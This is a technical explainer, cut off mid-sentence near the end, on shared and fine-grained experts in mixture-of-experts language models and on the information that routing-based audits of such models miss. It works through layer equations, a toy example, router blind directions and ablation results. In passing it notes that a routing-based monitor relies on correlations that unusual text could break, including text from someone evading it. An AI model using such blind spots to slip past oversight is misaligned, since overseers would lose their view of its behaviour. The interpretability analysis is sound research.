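# Shared experts and fine-grained experts: what routing-based audits of mixture-of-experts models miss

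## How shared and fine-grained experts work, and what a routing audit records

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model is a transformer in which some layers hold many sub-networks, called experts, and run only a few of them for each token (a word or a piece of a word). This design lets developers add parameters without adding computation at the same rate. DeepSeekMoE 16B, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2024, has about 16.4 billion parameters and uses about 2.8 billion of them for each token. A small component called the router selects the experts, and its selections are easy to log. The routing record is the log of which experts each token used and with what weights. A routing-based audit is an attempt to work out from that record what the model is doing.

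DeepSeekMoE changed the older MoE layer in two ways that affect what a routing audit can find. Some of its experts run for every token, regardless of what the router selects. The rest are small and numerous, so each token uses six of them, where older models used one or two. The effects on an audit follow largely from the layer's arithmetic.

### From a feed-forward layer to a routed one

A transformer block has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network (FFN) processes each token's vector by itself. Write $u_t$ for the vector of token $t$ after attention. The FFN multiplies $u_t$ by one matrix to get a longer vector of hidden units, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The block then adds the result to what came in:

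$$h_t = \mathrm{FFN}(u_t) + u_t$$

The output of an FFN is a sum over its hidden units. Splitting the hidden units into groups therefore gives smaller FFNs whose outputs add up exactly to the output of the original.

An MoE layer replaces the single FFN with $N$ of them, the experts. The router holds one vector $e_i$ for each expert. It takes the dot product of $e_i$ with the token's vector and converts the $N$ results into scores that sum to one (the softmax function):

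$$s_{i,t} = \frac{\exp(u_t \cdot e_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(u_t \cdot e_j)}$$

The layer keeps the $K$ highest scores and replaces the others with zero:

$$g_{i,t} = \begin{cases} s_{i,t} & \text{if } s_{i,t} \text{ is among the } K \text{ highest scores for token } t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The output is the weighted sum

$$h_t = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_{i,t}\,\mathrm{FFN}_i(u_t) + u_t$$

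*DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) starts from these equations, leaving out the normalisation steps for brevity. The gate weight is $g_{i,t}$, and an expert with a gate weight of zero need not run, which saves computation. GShard, an early large MoE transformer, used $K=2$, and Switch Transformer used $K=1$. Mixtral, which made the design popular among open-weight developers, runs two of the eight experts in each layer.

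### Splitting experts and setting some aside

Dai and colleagues criticized layers with eight or sixteen large experts for two reasons. First, each expert receives tokens on many subjects, so it has to store unrelated knowledge in the same parameters, and a single token can hardly use all of it at once. They call this knowledge hybridity. Second, tokens on different subjects still need some of the same knowledge, so several experts learn it separately and the model uses parameters to store copies. They call this knowledge redundancy. These arguments about what training tends to produce explain the design, but they don't by themselves establish that a trained model divides its knowledge this way.

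Fine-grained segmentation is the remedy for mixed knowledge. Dai and colleagues split each expert into $m$ smaller ones, each with $1/m$ of the hidden units, and run $mK$ of them instead of $K$, which keeps expert parameters and computation the same. Picking the pieces separately helps because a token can use a combination that no single large expert contained. If the router always picked the pieces of one original expert together and with equal weights, nothing would change, because the pieces would add up to that expert.

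For repeated knowledge the remedy is the shared expert. The designers set $K_s$ of the small experts aside and run them on every token, in the hope that common knowledge will collect there and leave the others free to specialise. To hold the cost constant, the router selects $K_s$ fewer experts from the rest. The complete layer is

$$h_t = \sum_{i=1}^{K_s} \mathrm{FFN}_i(u_t) + \sum_{i=K_s+1}^{mN} g_{i,t}\,\mathrm{FFN}_i(u_t) + u_t$$

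where the router computes scores as before but picks the $mK-K_s$ highest from experts $K_s+1$ to $mN$ only. (Dai and colleagues print $K+1$ as the start of the second sum. That must be a slip, since their own selection rule starts at $K_s+1$, and Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, print the corrected form.) It helps to have short names for the two counts that a routing record depends on: $N_r = mN-K_s$ routed experts, of which $K_r = mK-K_s$ run for each token.

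Dai and colleagues tested the design on a small model. They began with 16 standard-size experts, two of them active, split each into four, and made one of the resulting 64 small experts shared. The other 63 are routed, with seven active. The released 16B model has two shared experts and 64 routed ones with six active, each a quarter of the standard size. Its total of 66 experts is not a multiple of four, so it follows the recipe only loosely. Dai and colleagues kept one shared expert for every three active routed ones as they scaled up, and they stopped at quarter-size experts because very small ones run inefficiently on the hardware.

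The first sum in the layer equation has no gate weights, so a shared expert's output enters at full strength for every token. The router computes no score for it. By the additive property, two shared experts are equivalent to one FFN of twice the width. Dai and colleagues used this property when they configured 16 shared experts to imitate a large dense model (one without routing) for comparison. The shared part of a DeepSeekMoE layer is thus an ordinary dense feed-forward network beside a routed one. In vLLM, an open-source library for running language models, the code for such layers passes the token vectors straight to the shared experts without the router's scores.

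### The gate on Qwen's shared expert

One widely used variant departs from this equation in a way that matters to an auditor. In 2024, Alibaba's Qwen team announced Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which has four shared experts and 60 routed experts, four of which are active for each token. The team made the small experts by cutting an FFN into segments and initialised the model from Qwen-1.8B, an existing dense model.

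The released code builds only one shared expert. A user asked why in *Why is there only one shared expert in the code?*, a discussion thread on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, and someone guessed that a single network four times as wide replaced the advertised four. The configuration supports this guess. *Qwen2MoE*, Hugging Face's documentation of the model's standard implementation, lists 1,408 hidden units for a routed expert and 5,632 for the shared one, exactly four times as many. One wide shared expert performs the same computation as four smaller ones, as long as all four would carry the same weight.

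They do not carry a fixed weight, however. The code that the user quoted also defines a shared-expert gate: a linear map from the token's vector to a single number. The Qwen implementation in vLLM contains the matching operation. Its feed-forward class, when it has such a gate, squashes the gate's number to a value between zero and one with the sigmoid function $\sigma$ and multiplies the network's output by it. Read together, the two pieces of code give this layer:

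$$h_t = \sigma(w \cdot u_t)\,\mathrm{FFN}_{\text{shared}}(u_t) + \sum_{i=1}^{60} g_{i,t}\,\mathrm{FFN}_i(u_t) + u_t$$

Here $w$ is the learned vector of the shared gate. Qwen's shared expert therefore runs on every token, but the gate varies the strength of its output. This gate is computed separately from the softmax over routed experts, so a shared gate near one does not reduce the routed gate weights, and two tokens with identical routing can have quite different shared gates.

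Standard router logging does not record the shared gate's value. When an auditor turns logging on (it is off by default), the Transformers library returns an array for each layer with one value per token per expert. Hugging Face defines the expert count in that array as the number of routed experts, which is 60 in this model, so the array should have no entry for the shared gate. This inference from the documentation is easy to confirm on a loaded model. To record the shared gate, the auditor has to attach a hook, a small function that copies an intermediate value during the run, to the gate's module. The same documentation describes the returned values as both "raw" and "post-softmax" in a single line, so it is worth checking whether they sum to one before computing anything from them.

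### Which models have shared experts

Shared experts and small experts often appear in the same model, but a model can have one without the other. Li (2026) makes this point in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* with the example of Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 128 small experts and no shared one. The table compares five designs.

| Model | Shared experts | Routed experts | Routed experts active per token | Source of the counts |
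|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 2 | 64 | 6 | Dai and colleagues |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 4 (built as one, four times as wide) | 60 | 4 | Qwen |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | none | 128 | 8 | Li |
| gpt-oss-120B | none | 128 | 4 | Li |
| GLM-5 | 1 | 256 | 8 | Oakland University |

The last row comes from Oakland University's *Mixture of Experts (GLM-5)*, a teaching demonstration and not the developer's own report. Both it and Li's survey are secondary sources, so an auditor should take the counts from the configuration file of the exact model under study. DeepSeek kept the shared design as its models grew. Li describes DeepSeek-V2, with 236 billion parameters, as a scaled-up version of the same structure. Wang and Kantarcioglu count the DeepSeekMoE layer among the techniques behind DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, according to *DeepSeek* (Xiong, Wang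 and colleagues, 2025). The number of routed experts has also kept growing, and Kimi K2, with 1.04 trillion parameters, selects eight out of 384.

Qwen dropped the shared expert in its third generation. Li's explanation is that Qwen3 balances work between experts over a very large batch of text, which is a looser requirement than balance within each small batch. An expert may take most of the tokens in one document if other documents make up for it, and Li holds that commonly used abilities can then form among the routed experts without a place reserved for them. This explanation describes a substitute for the shared expert more than a fault in it, and it is Li's account of the decision, not a controlled comparison. Hugging Face's *Qwen3MoE* configuration omits the width of the shared expert, which the older Qwen configuration lists between the width of a routed expert and the number active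 per token.

Any common processing in Qwen3's MoE layers happens in experts that appear in the routing record, but in DeepSeekMoE much of that processing may happen in shared experts, which the record omits.

### The record and the usual statistics

A complete routing record contains the index numbers and gate weights of the active routed experts for each token at each MoE layer. DeepSeekMoE 16B has 28 layers, of which the first is dense and the other 27 each activate six routed experts per token, so the record contains 162 index numbers and 162 weights per token. A few thousand documents produce too much data to read directly, so auditors reduce it to summary statistics, usually one layer at a time.

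**Load** is the number of tokens that the router sends to an expert. For a set of $T$ tokens,

$$n_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[\text{expert } i \text{ is active for token } t], \qquad p_i = \frac{n_i}{K_r T}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. The share $p_i$ divides by the total number of selections, so the shares of all routed experts sum to one. A shared expert would have a load of $T$ on any text whatever, which is one reason why nobody bothers to log it.

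**Gate mass** adds up the weights instead of counting the tokens, $G_i = \sum_t g_{i,t}$, or averages them over the set. It distinguishes experts selected with low weights from those selected with high weights. Comparing gate mass between models takes care because they scale the weights differently. In the DeepSeekMoE equations, the selected weights are softmax values over all routed experts, so they sum to less than one. If the router weighted 64 experts equally, the six selected weights would sum to about 0.09. If it concentrated almost all the weight on those six, they would sum to nearly 1. Other models rescale the selected weights to sum to one, which is how Li writes the general MoE layer. The Qwen1.5-MoE configuration has a switch for this, which is off by default. Rescaling removes the information about how much of the total weight went to the selected experts. It also changes the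 size of the routed part of the layer relative to any shared part.

**Entropy of the load** measures how evenly the tokens spread over the experts:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{N_r} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

With 64 routed experts and equal loads, $H$ is 6 bits. If 16 of them split all the tokens equally, $H$ would be 4 bits. Li uses a related measure, the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the loads divided by their mean. It is zero when all loads are equal.

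**Overlap of expert sets** compares two topics, say law and chemistry. The auditor takes the few experts with the highest load (or gate mass) on each topic, $S_A$ and $S_B$, and computes the number they have in common over the number that appear in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|S_A \cap S_B|}{|S_A \cup S_B|}$$

Low overlap suggests that the topics use different experts. It should be compared with the overlap expected by chance, which falls as the number of experts grows. Two random pairs drawn from eight experts share a quarter of their members on average, while two random sets of six drawn from 64 share about 9 per cent. A fine-grained model can therefore have lower raw overlap than a coarse one without being more specialised.

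### How load balancing shapes the record

None of these statistics reflects the content of the text alone, because developers deliberately push the router towards equal loads during training. Left alone, a router may settle on a few favourites and starve the other experts of training, a failure known as routing collapse. Uneven loads also slow the system down when the experts sit on different machines. The usual countermeasure is an extra term in the training loss. In the version that Dai and colleagues use,

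$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{balance}} = \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{N_r} f_i P_i, \qquad f_i = N_r\,p_i, \qquad P_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_{i,t}$$

The factor $f_i$ is an expert's load relative to an equal share, so 1 is exactly average, and $P_i$ is its average score over all tokens, including those not routed to it. An overloaded expert has a high $f_i$, so its scores add more to the loss, and training lowers them. The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of this loss. It is 0.01 in the small test model and 0.001 in the 16B model, where Dai and colleagues found that a higher value would hurt performance. The sum includes only routed experts, because a shared expert receives every token by design and has no load to balance.

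Wang and Kantarcioglu point out that this loss can miss uneven loads. The relative loads $f_i$ always sum to $N_r$, so if the experts' average scores are equal, the loss is the same however uneven the loads are. Suppose a layer has three experts and runs one per token. The first scores 1/3 on every token, while the other two alternate between 1/2 and 1/6. All three average 1/3, but the first never runs. Wang and Kantarcioglu leave open whether trained routers come near such a state.

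High entropy over a broad sample of text thus comes partly from the training objective, so it is weak evidence that a model lacks specialised experts. Li also warns that balanced loads do not necessarily indicate useful specialisation. Differences between topics are more informative, because a router can balance load overall while sending different topics to different experts.

DeepSeek-V3 relies mainly on another method, which Wang and Kantarcioglu also describe. Each routed expert has a bias $b_i$. During training, the system lowers the bias by a small step when the expert has too many tokens and raises it when the expert has too few. The router selects the experts with the highest $s_{i,t}+b_i$, but the gate weight is still $s_{i,t}$, without the bias. GLM-5 works the same way, according to the Oakland demonstration. Both models score each expert independently between zero and one, whereas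 the original DeepSeekMoE layer uses a softmax over all routed experts. An expert with a large positive bias can collect many tokens at low gate weights, so ranking experts by load may give a different order than ranking them by gate mass. DeepSeek-V2 also restricts each token to experts on a small number of devices, as Li reports, so an expert may be missing from a token's record partly because of the device it was on.

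## What a routing record can and cannot contain

An auditor can allow for load balancing by comparing topics with one another, since training applied the same pressure to the router on all of them. But a layer's routing record contains no trace of its shared expert's work, so no choice of baseline or statistic can recover that work from the record. This follows from the layer equation alone.

### A load that never changes

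Since a shared expert's load always equals the number of tokens, its entry in a record would be 1 every time, whether the text was a contract or a recipe. Information theory has a standard measure for what such an entry is worth. The mutual information between an input $X$ and an observation $A$ is the average reduction in uncertainty about $X$ that comes from observing $A$, and it can never exceed the entropy of $A$:

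$$I(X;A) \le H(A)$$

A shared expert runs on every token, so its activation has zero entropy and carries no information about the input. A routed expert in DeepSeekMoE 16B that runs for six tokens in every 64 has an activation entropy of about 0.45 bits per token, so an auditor can learn up to that much from whether it ran.

A shared expert is "always active" in the sense that it runs on every token, but what it computes varies from token to token. It applies the same matrices each time, and each token's vector produces different values in the hidden units and a different output vector.

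Real software complicates this in two ways. The gate on Qwen1.5-MoE's shared expert carries information about the input, if the auditor logs it. Serving software may also treat shared experts as routed ones. vLLM's documentation describes a check for whether a shared expert can run as several extra routed experts, which requires its width to equal their combined width. A log taken after such a conversion could contain constant entries. In DeepSeekMoE 16B, two constant entries would lower the entropy of perfectly balanced loads from 6 bits to about 5.56, and an auditor who overlooked them would conclude that the router spreads load less evenly than it does.

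### Two tokens with the same record

A small example that can be worked by hand shows what a routing record leaves out. Each token's vector has two coordinates, $u=(a,b)$. The layer has one shared expert and two routed experts, and only one routed expert runs per token. The router's vectors are $e_1=(1,0)$ and $e_2=(-1,0)$, so its scores depend only on $a$. The first routed expert outputs $(\max(a,0),\,0)$ and the shared expert outputs $(0,\,\max(b,0))$. Two tokens, P and Q, have the same $a$ but different $b$.

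| | Token P | Token Q |
|---|---|---|
| Vector $u$ | (1, 2) | (1, −2) |
| Routing record | expert 1, weight 0.88 | expert 1, weight 0.88 |
| Weighted output of the routed expert | (0.88, 0) | (0.88, 0) |
| Output of the shared expert | (0, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Layer output $h$ | (1.88, 4) | (1.88, −2) |

The records are identical and the layer outputs are not. Some of the difference was already in the inputs, which the layer adds back at the end, but the layer's own additions also differ: (0.88, 2) for P and (0.88, 0) for Q. All of that difference comes from the shared expert. (The example survives the usual normalisation step, which the equations leave out, because the two vectors have the same length and the step rescales them equally.)

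Real layers have the same blind spot on a larger scale. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) splits each token's vector into two perpendicular parts. The visible part lies in the span of the router's weight vectors, and the blind part is the remainder. The router's scores are dot products with those weight vectors, so the blind part contributes zero to every score. In the toy layer, $a$ is visible and $b$ is blind.

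The number of visible directions cannot exceed the number of routed experts, $E$. In *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026) lower this limit to $E-1$, because adding the same amount to every score changes neither the softmax values nor the selection. They confirmed the count on four models, including an IBM model with shared experts and 62 routed experts, whose router responds to 61 directions. When they computed the scores from each model's visible directions alone, every model selected the same experts as before and its loss didn't change.

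DeepSeekMoE 16B has vectors of 2,048 coordinates and 64 routed experts. Each router can therefore respond to at most 63 directions, about 3 per cent of the total, while the shared experts receive the whole vector. Routers that score each expert independently, as in DeepSeek-V3, can respond to one more direction, because adding the same amount to every score changes their gate weights.

The usual record contains less than the router's full scores. For a softmax router, the ratio of two gate weights gives an exact linear measurement of the token's vector:

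$$\ln\frac{g_{i,t}}{g_{j,t}} = u_t\cdot(e_i-e_j)$$

Six weights give five such measurements. The record implies nothing about the 58 experts that did not run except that their scores were lower. An auditor who logs all 64 scores can recover all 63 directions with little extra effort, but still cannot recover the other 1,985.

A router that responds to 3 per cent of the directions in a token's vector may capture more or less than 3 per cent of the information that matters. Ye and colleagues found, across six models, that router weights concentrate on the coordinates with the largest activations. A classifier given only the top 2 per cent of coordinates predicted the highest-scoring expert with 38 to 78 per cent accuracy, compared with 1 to 4 per cent for random coordinates. Labzin and colleagues instead took the directions in which the vectors vary most, the same number as the router responds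 to, and trained a decoder to recover the router's scores from them. In the IBM model, the decoder recovered 59 per cent of the selected experts, compared with 99.8 per cent from the router's own directions. The router therefore depends heavily on large coordinates, but much of the variation between tokens lies in directions it doesn't respond to.

A difference that is invisible at one layer can still affect the record at the next. Ye and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the next layer's top expert, and got about 65 to 75 per cent accuracy from the blind part and about 35 per cent from the visible part. Tokens P and Q may well be routed differently one layer later. A record of all layers therefore misses less than a record of one, and two tokens that match at every layer are probably more alike than two that match at one. But the record doesn't show what caused a later divergence.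 It could be the shared expert, attention, or content that was already in the vector and that the later router measures but the earlier one didn't.

### Which expert ran, and what it did

A routing record doesn't show what a routed expert computes either. It contains the expert's index and gate weight, but not the function that turns the token's vector into an output. Replacing the first routed expert in the toy layer with one that outputs zero, or something harmful, would not change the record of that layer.

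An auditor can still use the index to identify which parameters could have affected the token at that layer and rule out the rest. In DeepSeekMoE 16B, this excludes 58 of the 64 routed experts. With indices from many texts, the auditor can also profile each expert by the kinds of tokens it runs on, then form a hypothesis about the expert and test it. Neither use works for a shared expert, because it runs on every token. The auditor already knows that it ran, and its profile is the entire corpus.

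### How much computation goes unrecorded

The cost of running an expert is proportional to its width, so the shared part of the active expert computation is easy to calculate. For DeepSeekMoE 16B and for DeepSeekMoE 2B, the small test model that Dai and colleagues trained, it is enough to count the active experts, which all have the same size. For Qwen1.5-MoE, it follows from the default widths of the shared and routed experts in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*:

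$$\frac{5632}{5632 + 4\times 1408} = \frac{5632}{11264} = \frac{1}{2}$$

| Model | Shared part of active expert computation | Routed part |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE 2B | 1 of 8 (12.5%) | 7 of 8 |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 2 of 8 (25%) | 6 of 8 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 1/2 (50%) | 1/2 |

These fractions cover only the experts. The routing record also omits attention, which is the only part of the model that moves information between tokens, and any dense feed-forward layers, such as the first one in DeepSeekMoE 16B. Dai and colleagues kept that layer dense because expert loads there were especially slow to balance.

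Qwen1.5-MoE's settings allow a fuller estimate. The copy on Hugging Face lists 24 layers and vectors of 2,048 coordinates. Each expert has three matrices (a common variant of the two-matrix FFN), which gives each routed expert about 8.65 million parameters. The four routed experts active in each layer use 0.83 billion parameters across all 24 layers. The shared experts use the same number, and attention adds about 0.40 billion. The total of 2.06 billion is close to the 2.0 billion active parameters, excluding embeddings, that Qwen reports. Routed experts therefore hold about 40 per cent of the parameters that process a token, and the routing record covers only those.

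An expert's share of the computation does not measure its influence, since a narrow expert may matter much more than a wide one. The next section uses training comparisons to examine how far trained models rely on their shared experts. The shares do limit how much an auditor can claim to have covered. An audit that accounts for every routed expert in Qwen1.5-MoE covers half of the expert computation.

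### What the gate weights add up to

In many models the gate weights sum to one, so they can be misread as percentages of the layer's output. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a general layer that rescales the weights of the selected routed experts to sum to one, then adds the shared experts' outputs separately, with no weights. A gate weight of 0.4 therefore means 40 per cent of the weight within the routed part, and does not indicate how large the routed part is relative to the shared part.

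Consider a layer with two shared experts and six active routed ones, and assume for the sake of arithmetic that all eight outputs have the same length and point the same way. Each shared expert enters at full strength, so together they contribute 2 units. If the gate weights sum to one, the routed experts together contribute 1 unit, a third of the total, although six of the eight active experts are routed. More generally, if the gate weights sum to $S$, the routed fraction is

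$$\frac{S}{2+S}$$

The original DeepSeekMoE design does not rescale the selected weights, so $S$ is below one. The routed fraction falls to 13 per cent when $S=0.3$, and below 5 per cent when the router scores all 64 experts about equally.

These figures are not estimates for a trained model. Training can make the routed experts' outputs longer to compensate for small weights, and the lengths of outputs that point in different directions do not simply add. But the example shows why an auditor cannot determine an expert's contribution from gate mass alone. The size of a contribution is the gate weight times the length of the output vector, and the record contains only the weight, so the auditor also has to measure the vectors.

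### Small experts and their combinations

Splitting experts causes a different sort of trouble. Here the raw record contains the relevant information, and the usual statistics discard it.

Dai and colleagues illustrate the benefit of splitting experts by counting the possible expert sets. A router that selects 2 of 16 experts can form 120 different pairs. If each expert is split into four and the router selects 8 of 64, it can form 4,426,165,368 sets. Their small model sets one expert aside as shared and selects 7 of the remaining 63, which gives exactly an eighth as many. The table gives, in bits, the most that the choice of set could convey about one token at one layer.

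| Routed experts selected | Possible sets | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 16 | 120 | 6.9 |
| 8 of 64 | 4,426,165,368 | 32.0 |
| 7 of 63 (DeepSeekMoE 2B) | 553,270,671 | 29.0 |
| 6 of 64 (DeepSeekMoE 16B) | 74,974,368 | 26.2 |
| 4 of 60 (Qwen1.5-MoE) | 487,635 | 18.9 |

GLM-5 selects 8 of 256 experts, according to Oakland University, so there are about 410 trillion possible sets. This helps auditors in one respect, because a fine-grained record can hold far more detail about each token than a coarse one. But a table of loads reduces the record of a DeepSeekMoE 16B layer to 64 numbers, one per expert, and the experts could be selected together in a great many different ways and still produce the same numbers.

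An example with four experts, A, B, C and D, is enough to show this. Two experts run for each token, with equal gate weights.

| Pattern | Sets in use | Share of selections per expert | Entropy of the loads | Entropy of the sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed partners | AB and CD, equally often | 25% | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Exchanged partners | AC and BD, equally often | 25% | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Free mixing | all six pairs, equally often | 25% | 2 bits | 2.58 bits |

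Loads, gate mass and load entropy are the same in all three rows. With fixed partners, A and B act as a single expert of twice the width, so describing A alone would mean attributing to it half of something that only the pair produces. With free mixing, A contributes to three different combinations and may serve a different purpose in each.

Suppose the router uses fixed partners on legal text and exchanged partners on chemistry. Every expert then has the same load on both subjects, so an auditor who compares loads will find no difference, even though no legal token uses the same pair of experts as any chemistry token. Training is unlikely to produce such a router, because subjects usually shift the loads at least a little, but the example shows that equal loads are weak evidence that a model handles two subjects alike.

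Counting whole sets is not a practical remedy. A DeepSeekMoE 16B layer has 75 million possible sets, and a sample of a million tokens can contain at most a million of them, about 1.3 per cent. Most sets would never appear, and many others would appear only once. Counting pairs is easier because 64 experts form only 2,016 pairs. Pair counts would distinguish the three patterns in the table, but they can miss structure that involves three or more experts together.

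Experts also act jointly across layers. Ye and colleagues plotted the paths of 500 colons through Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 48 MoE layers. Colons in Python type annotations, colons that introduce a list or a quotation, and colons that separate hours from minutes took visibly different paths. In gpt-oss-20b, they grouped about ten million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text by their path through layers 8 to 16. One group contained the word "overseas" and two Chinese words for it. They conclude that a path has a coherent meaning even though an individual expert serves unrelated purposes. Their paths include only the highest-scoring expert in each layer, so they leave out joint patterns within a layer. The groups they print are examples, which they describe as representative of thousands. Even so, such groups would be hard to explain if single-expert loads captured everything in the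 record.

### What a shared expert may leave for the others to learn

He and colleagues express mathematically the hope that shared experts absorb common knowledge, and their formulation changes how an auditor should interpret a routed expert's profile.

They consider a function to be learned from noisy examples, with the inputs divided into two regions, $\mathcal{X}_1$ and $\mathcal{X}_2$. A router sends each region to its own expert. The function has a common component and a separate remainder for each region:

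$$f_0(x) = f_S(x) + \mathbf{1}[x\in\mathcal{X}_1]\,f_{R,1}(x) + \mathbf{1}[x\in\mathcal{X}_2]\,f_{R,2}(x)$$

Without a shared expert, the expert for region $j$ has to learn all of $f_S+f_{R,j}$, whereas with one it has to learn only the remainder $f_{R,j}$. Both designs can represent the same function if the routed experts are flexible enough, so any advantage comes from needing less data. He and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the shared design performs better when the routed experts' learning method learns the remainders well and the full functions badly.

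In their example, the common component is a straight line, and the remainders are sums of a few sine and cosine waves that repeat exactly within each region. The routed experts can only fit such waves. If a shared expert fits the line, the squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of examples $n$ grows. If the routed experts must approximate the line with waves, the error shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$. With $K$ waves, the misfit is proportional to $1/K$ and the error from estimating them is proportional to $K/n$, so the total is smallest when $K$ is near $\sqrt{n}$. A hundredfold increase in data therefore reduces the error a hundredfold with the shared expert and only tenfold without it.

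The gap depends on the mismatch, as He and colleagues acknowledge, and disappears if the routed experts can also fit a straight line. In DeepSeekMoE the shared and routed experts are networks of the same kind, so neither is inherently better suited to the common component. The proof also assumes a known, fixed division into regions with one routed expert per input, and the analysis leaves out load balancing and the joint training of router and experts. The analysis shows that a shared expert can leave the others to learn only the remainders, and under what conditions this helps, but whether this happened in a particular model has to be tested empirically.

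If it did happen, a routed expert's profile is easy to misread. An expert that runs mostly on French text may contain only what French requires beyond the processing common to all languages. The profile would correctly show where the expert applies, but readers could overestimate what the expert contains. He and colleagues mention an extreme case in which the common component is complicated and what remains for each routed expert is a constant. The router then sorts the inputs into clear regions, each with its own expert, and each expert adds one fixed number.

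The division of labour isn't even unique. Take a layer whose gate weights sum to one, choose any function $q$ of the token's vector, add it to the shared expert and subtract it from every routed expert. The output stays the same, because

$$\bigl(f_S + q\bigr) + \sum_i g_i\,\bigl(f_i - q\bigr) = f_S + \sum_i g_i f_i \qquad\text{when } \sum_i g_i = 1$$

The router is unchanged, so the record at this layer is also the same, as is everything in later layers. Two models could agree in every output and every routing decision and still differ in which experts do the common work. Real experts have limited width, so they could make only some of these exchanges exactly. He and colleagues encounter a related difficulty in estimation. Fitting the common component first may not recover $f_S$ unless the analyst imposes further conditions, because the remainders can overlap with it.

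### Evidence about the input and evidence about the computation

Routing can still be very informative about the input. The router and the shared expert receive the same vector $u_t$. If tokens from legal text go to different experts than other tokens, their vectors must already differ, and the shared expert receives that difference too. A routing-based classifier can therefore detect legal text reliably even in a model whose shared experts do all the processing specific to legal text.

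If both routed experts in the toy layer output zero, the router still sends tokens with positive $a$ to expert 1 and tokens with negative $a$ to expert 2. The record therefore still reveals the sign of $a$ without error, even though the routed experts contribute nothing. If the shared expert has a hidden unit that depends on $a$, all the processing of that property takes place in the shared expert, which the record omits.

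Ye and colleagues offer some evidence on which properties of the input a routing record is likely to reveal. They clustered tokens by the visible part of their vectors and, separately, by the blind part. In samples of ten tokens per cluster, the blind clusters averaged 1.1 different tokens, so they were mostly the same token repeated. The visible clusters averaged 4.3 different tokens, which were grouped by their function in context. Language, token identity and position were mainly in the blind part, especially in the middle layers. A record from those layers should therefore be better evidence of a token's role than of its identity or language.

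A routing record can still provide evidence about the blind part. The blind part alone predicted the current layer's top expert with about 67 per cent accuracy. Since it has no effect on the router's scores, it can do this only because the two parts are correlated in ordinary text. In the toy layer, if $a$ and $b$ usually rise and fall together, the record is decent evidence about $b$, which the router never uses. An auditor can use such correlations, but they may fail on unusual text, and someone trying to evade a monitor has a reason to produce it.

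Identical routing also does not show that a model treats two inputs alike, as tokens P and Q demonstrate. An auditor who finds that legal text goes mostly to experts 12 and 40 has good evidence that the token vectors at that layer distinguish legal text from other text. To find out whether experts 12 and 40 use that distinction, or whether the shared expert does, the auditor has to measure the experts' outputs or remove the experts.

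## Training matched models with and without shared experts

The layer equation does not determine how much shared experts contribute to a trained model's performance, so researchers measure this by training models that differ in their shared experts and as little else as possible. They then compare the models' losses, or disturb individual experts and measure how much performance drops. Released models usually have no matched model to compare against, so most of this evidence concerns small models trained for these experiments.

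### Disabling a shared expert and training with more of them

Dai and colleagues ran both kinds of test on DeepSeekMoE 2B, which has one shared expert and seven active routed ones. They switched off the shared expert in the finished model and let the router select an eighth routed expert instead, which kept the amount of computation the same. The loss on the Pile, a large text dataset, rose from 1.808 to 2.414. This loss is the average negative log probability the model assigns to the correct next token, and its exponential, the perplexity, rose from about 6.1 to 11.2. Without its shared expert, DeepSeekMoE 2B did worse than a dense model with a tenth of the parameters trained on the same text, which had a loss of 2.060.

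Dai and colleagues also trained models from scratch with one, two or four shared experts, always with 64 experts in total and eight active. The losses were practically the same, at 1.808, 1.806 and 1.811 respectively.

These results are compatible because the interventions come at different times. In a finished model, the routed experts never had to learn what the shared expert supplies, and later layers have adapted to its output. An extra routed expert, which the router ranked below the other seven, can't make up for the loss. When training starts from scratch, nothing has adapted yet, so the same abilities can be learned by one, two or four always-active experts. The jump to 2.414 therefore measures how much one trained model depends on its shared expert. A designer can infer little from that dependence about how many shared experts to use, and an auditor can't infer much about the dependence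 from the number chosen.

Removing routed experts did much less harm. When Dai and colleagues cut the active routed experts in the finished model from seven to four, the loss was comparable to their GShard baseline's 1.867. Removing three routed experts therefore raised the loss by roughly 0.06, about a tenth of the increase from removing the shared one. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the three experts removed had the lowest gate weights.

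DeepSeekMoE 2B depends more on its top-scoring routed experts than a comparable GShard model does. For each token, Dai and colleagues barred the highest-scoring fraction of routed experts and made the router choose from the rest. They chose a GShard model with experts one and a half times the standard size because it has the same Pile loss as DeepSeekMoE when nothing is barred. DeepSeekMoE's loss rose faster as they barred more experts, and they conclude that its routed experts duplicate one another less. The GShard model has no shared expert, but it also has 16 large experts instead of 63 small ones and 50 per cent more expert parameters. The test therefore can't separate the effect of sharing an expert from the effect of splitting experts into smaller ones. The choice of routed experts still mattered even though the shared expert ran throughout, which is a reason not to dismiss the router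 in models with shared experts.

### Whether shared experts improve training

Dai and colleagues had less evidence on whether a model should have a shared expert at all. They turned one of GShard's 16 experts into a shared one, and most benchmark scores improved. Two industrial groups have since varied the shared part across many more models.

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, ran 446 controlled experiments and fitted a formula on models with 133 million to 3.4 billion parameters. Let $r$ be the fraction of active experts that are shared. With everything else fixed, the loss follows a shallow parabola:

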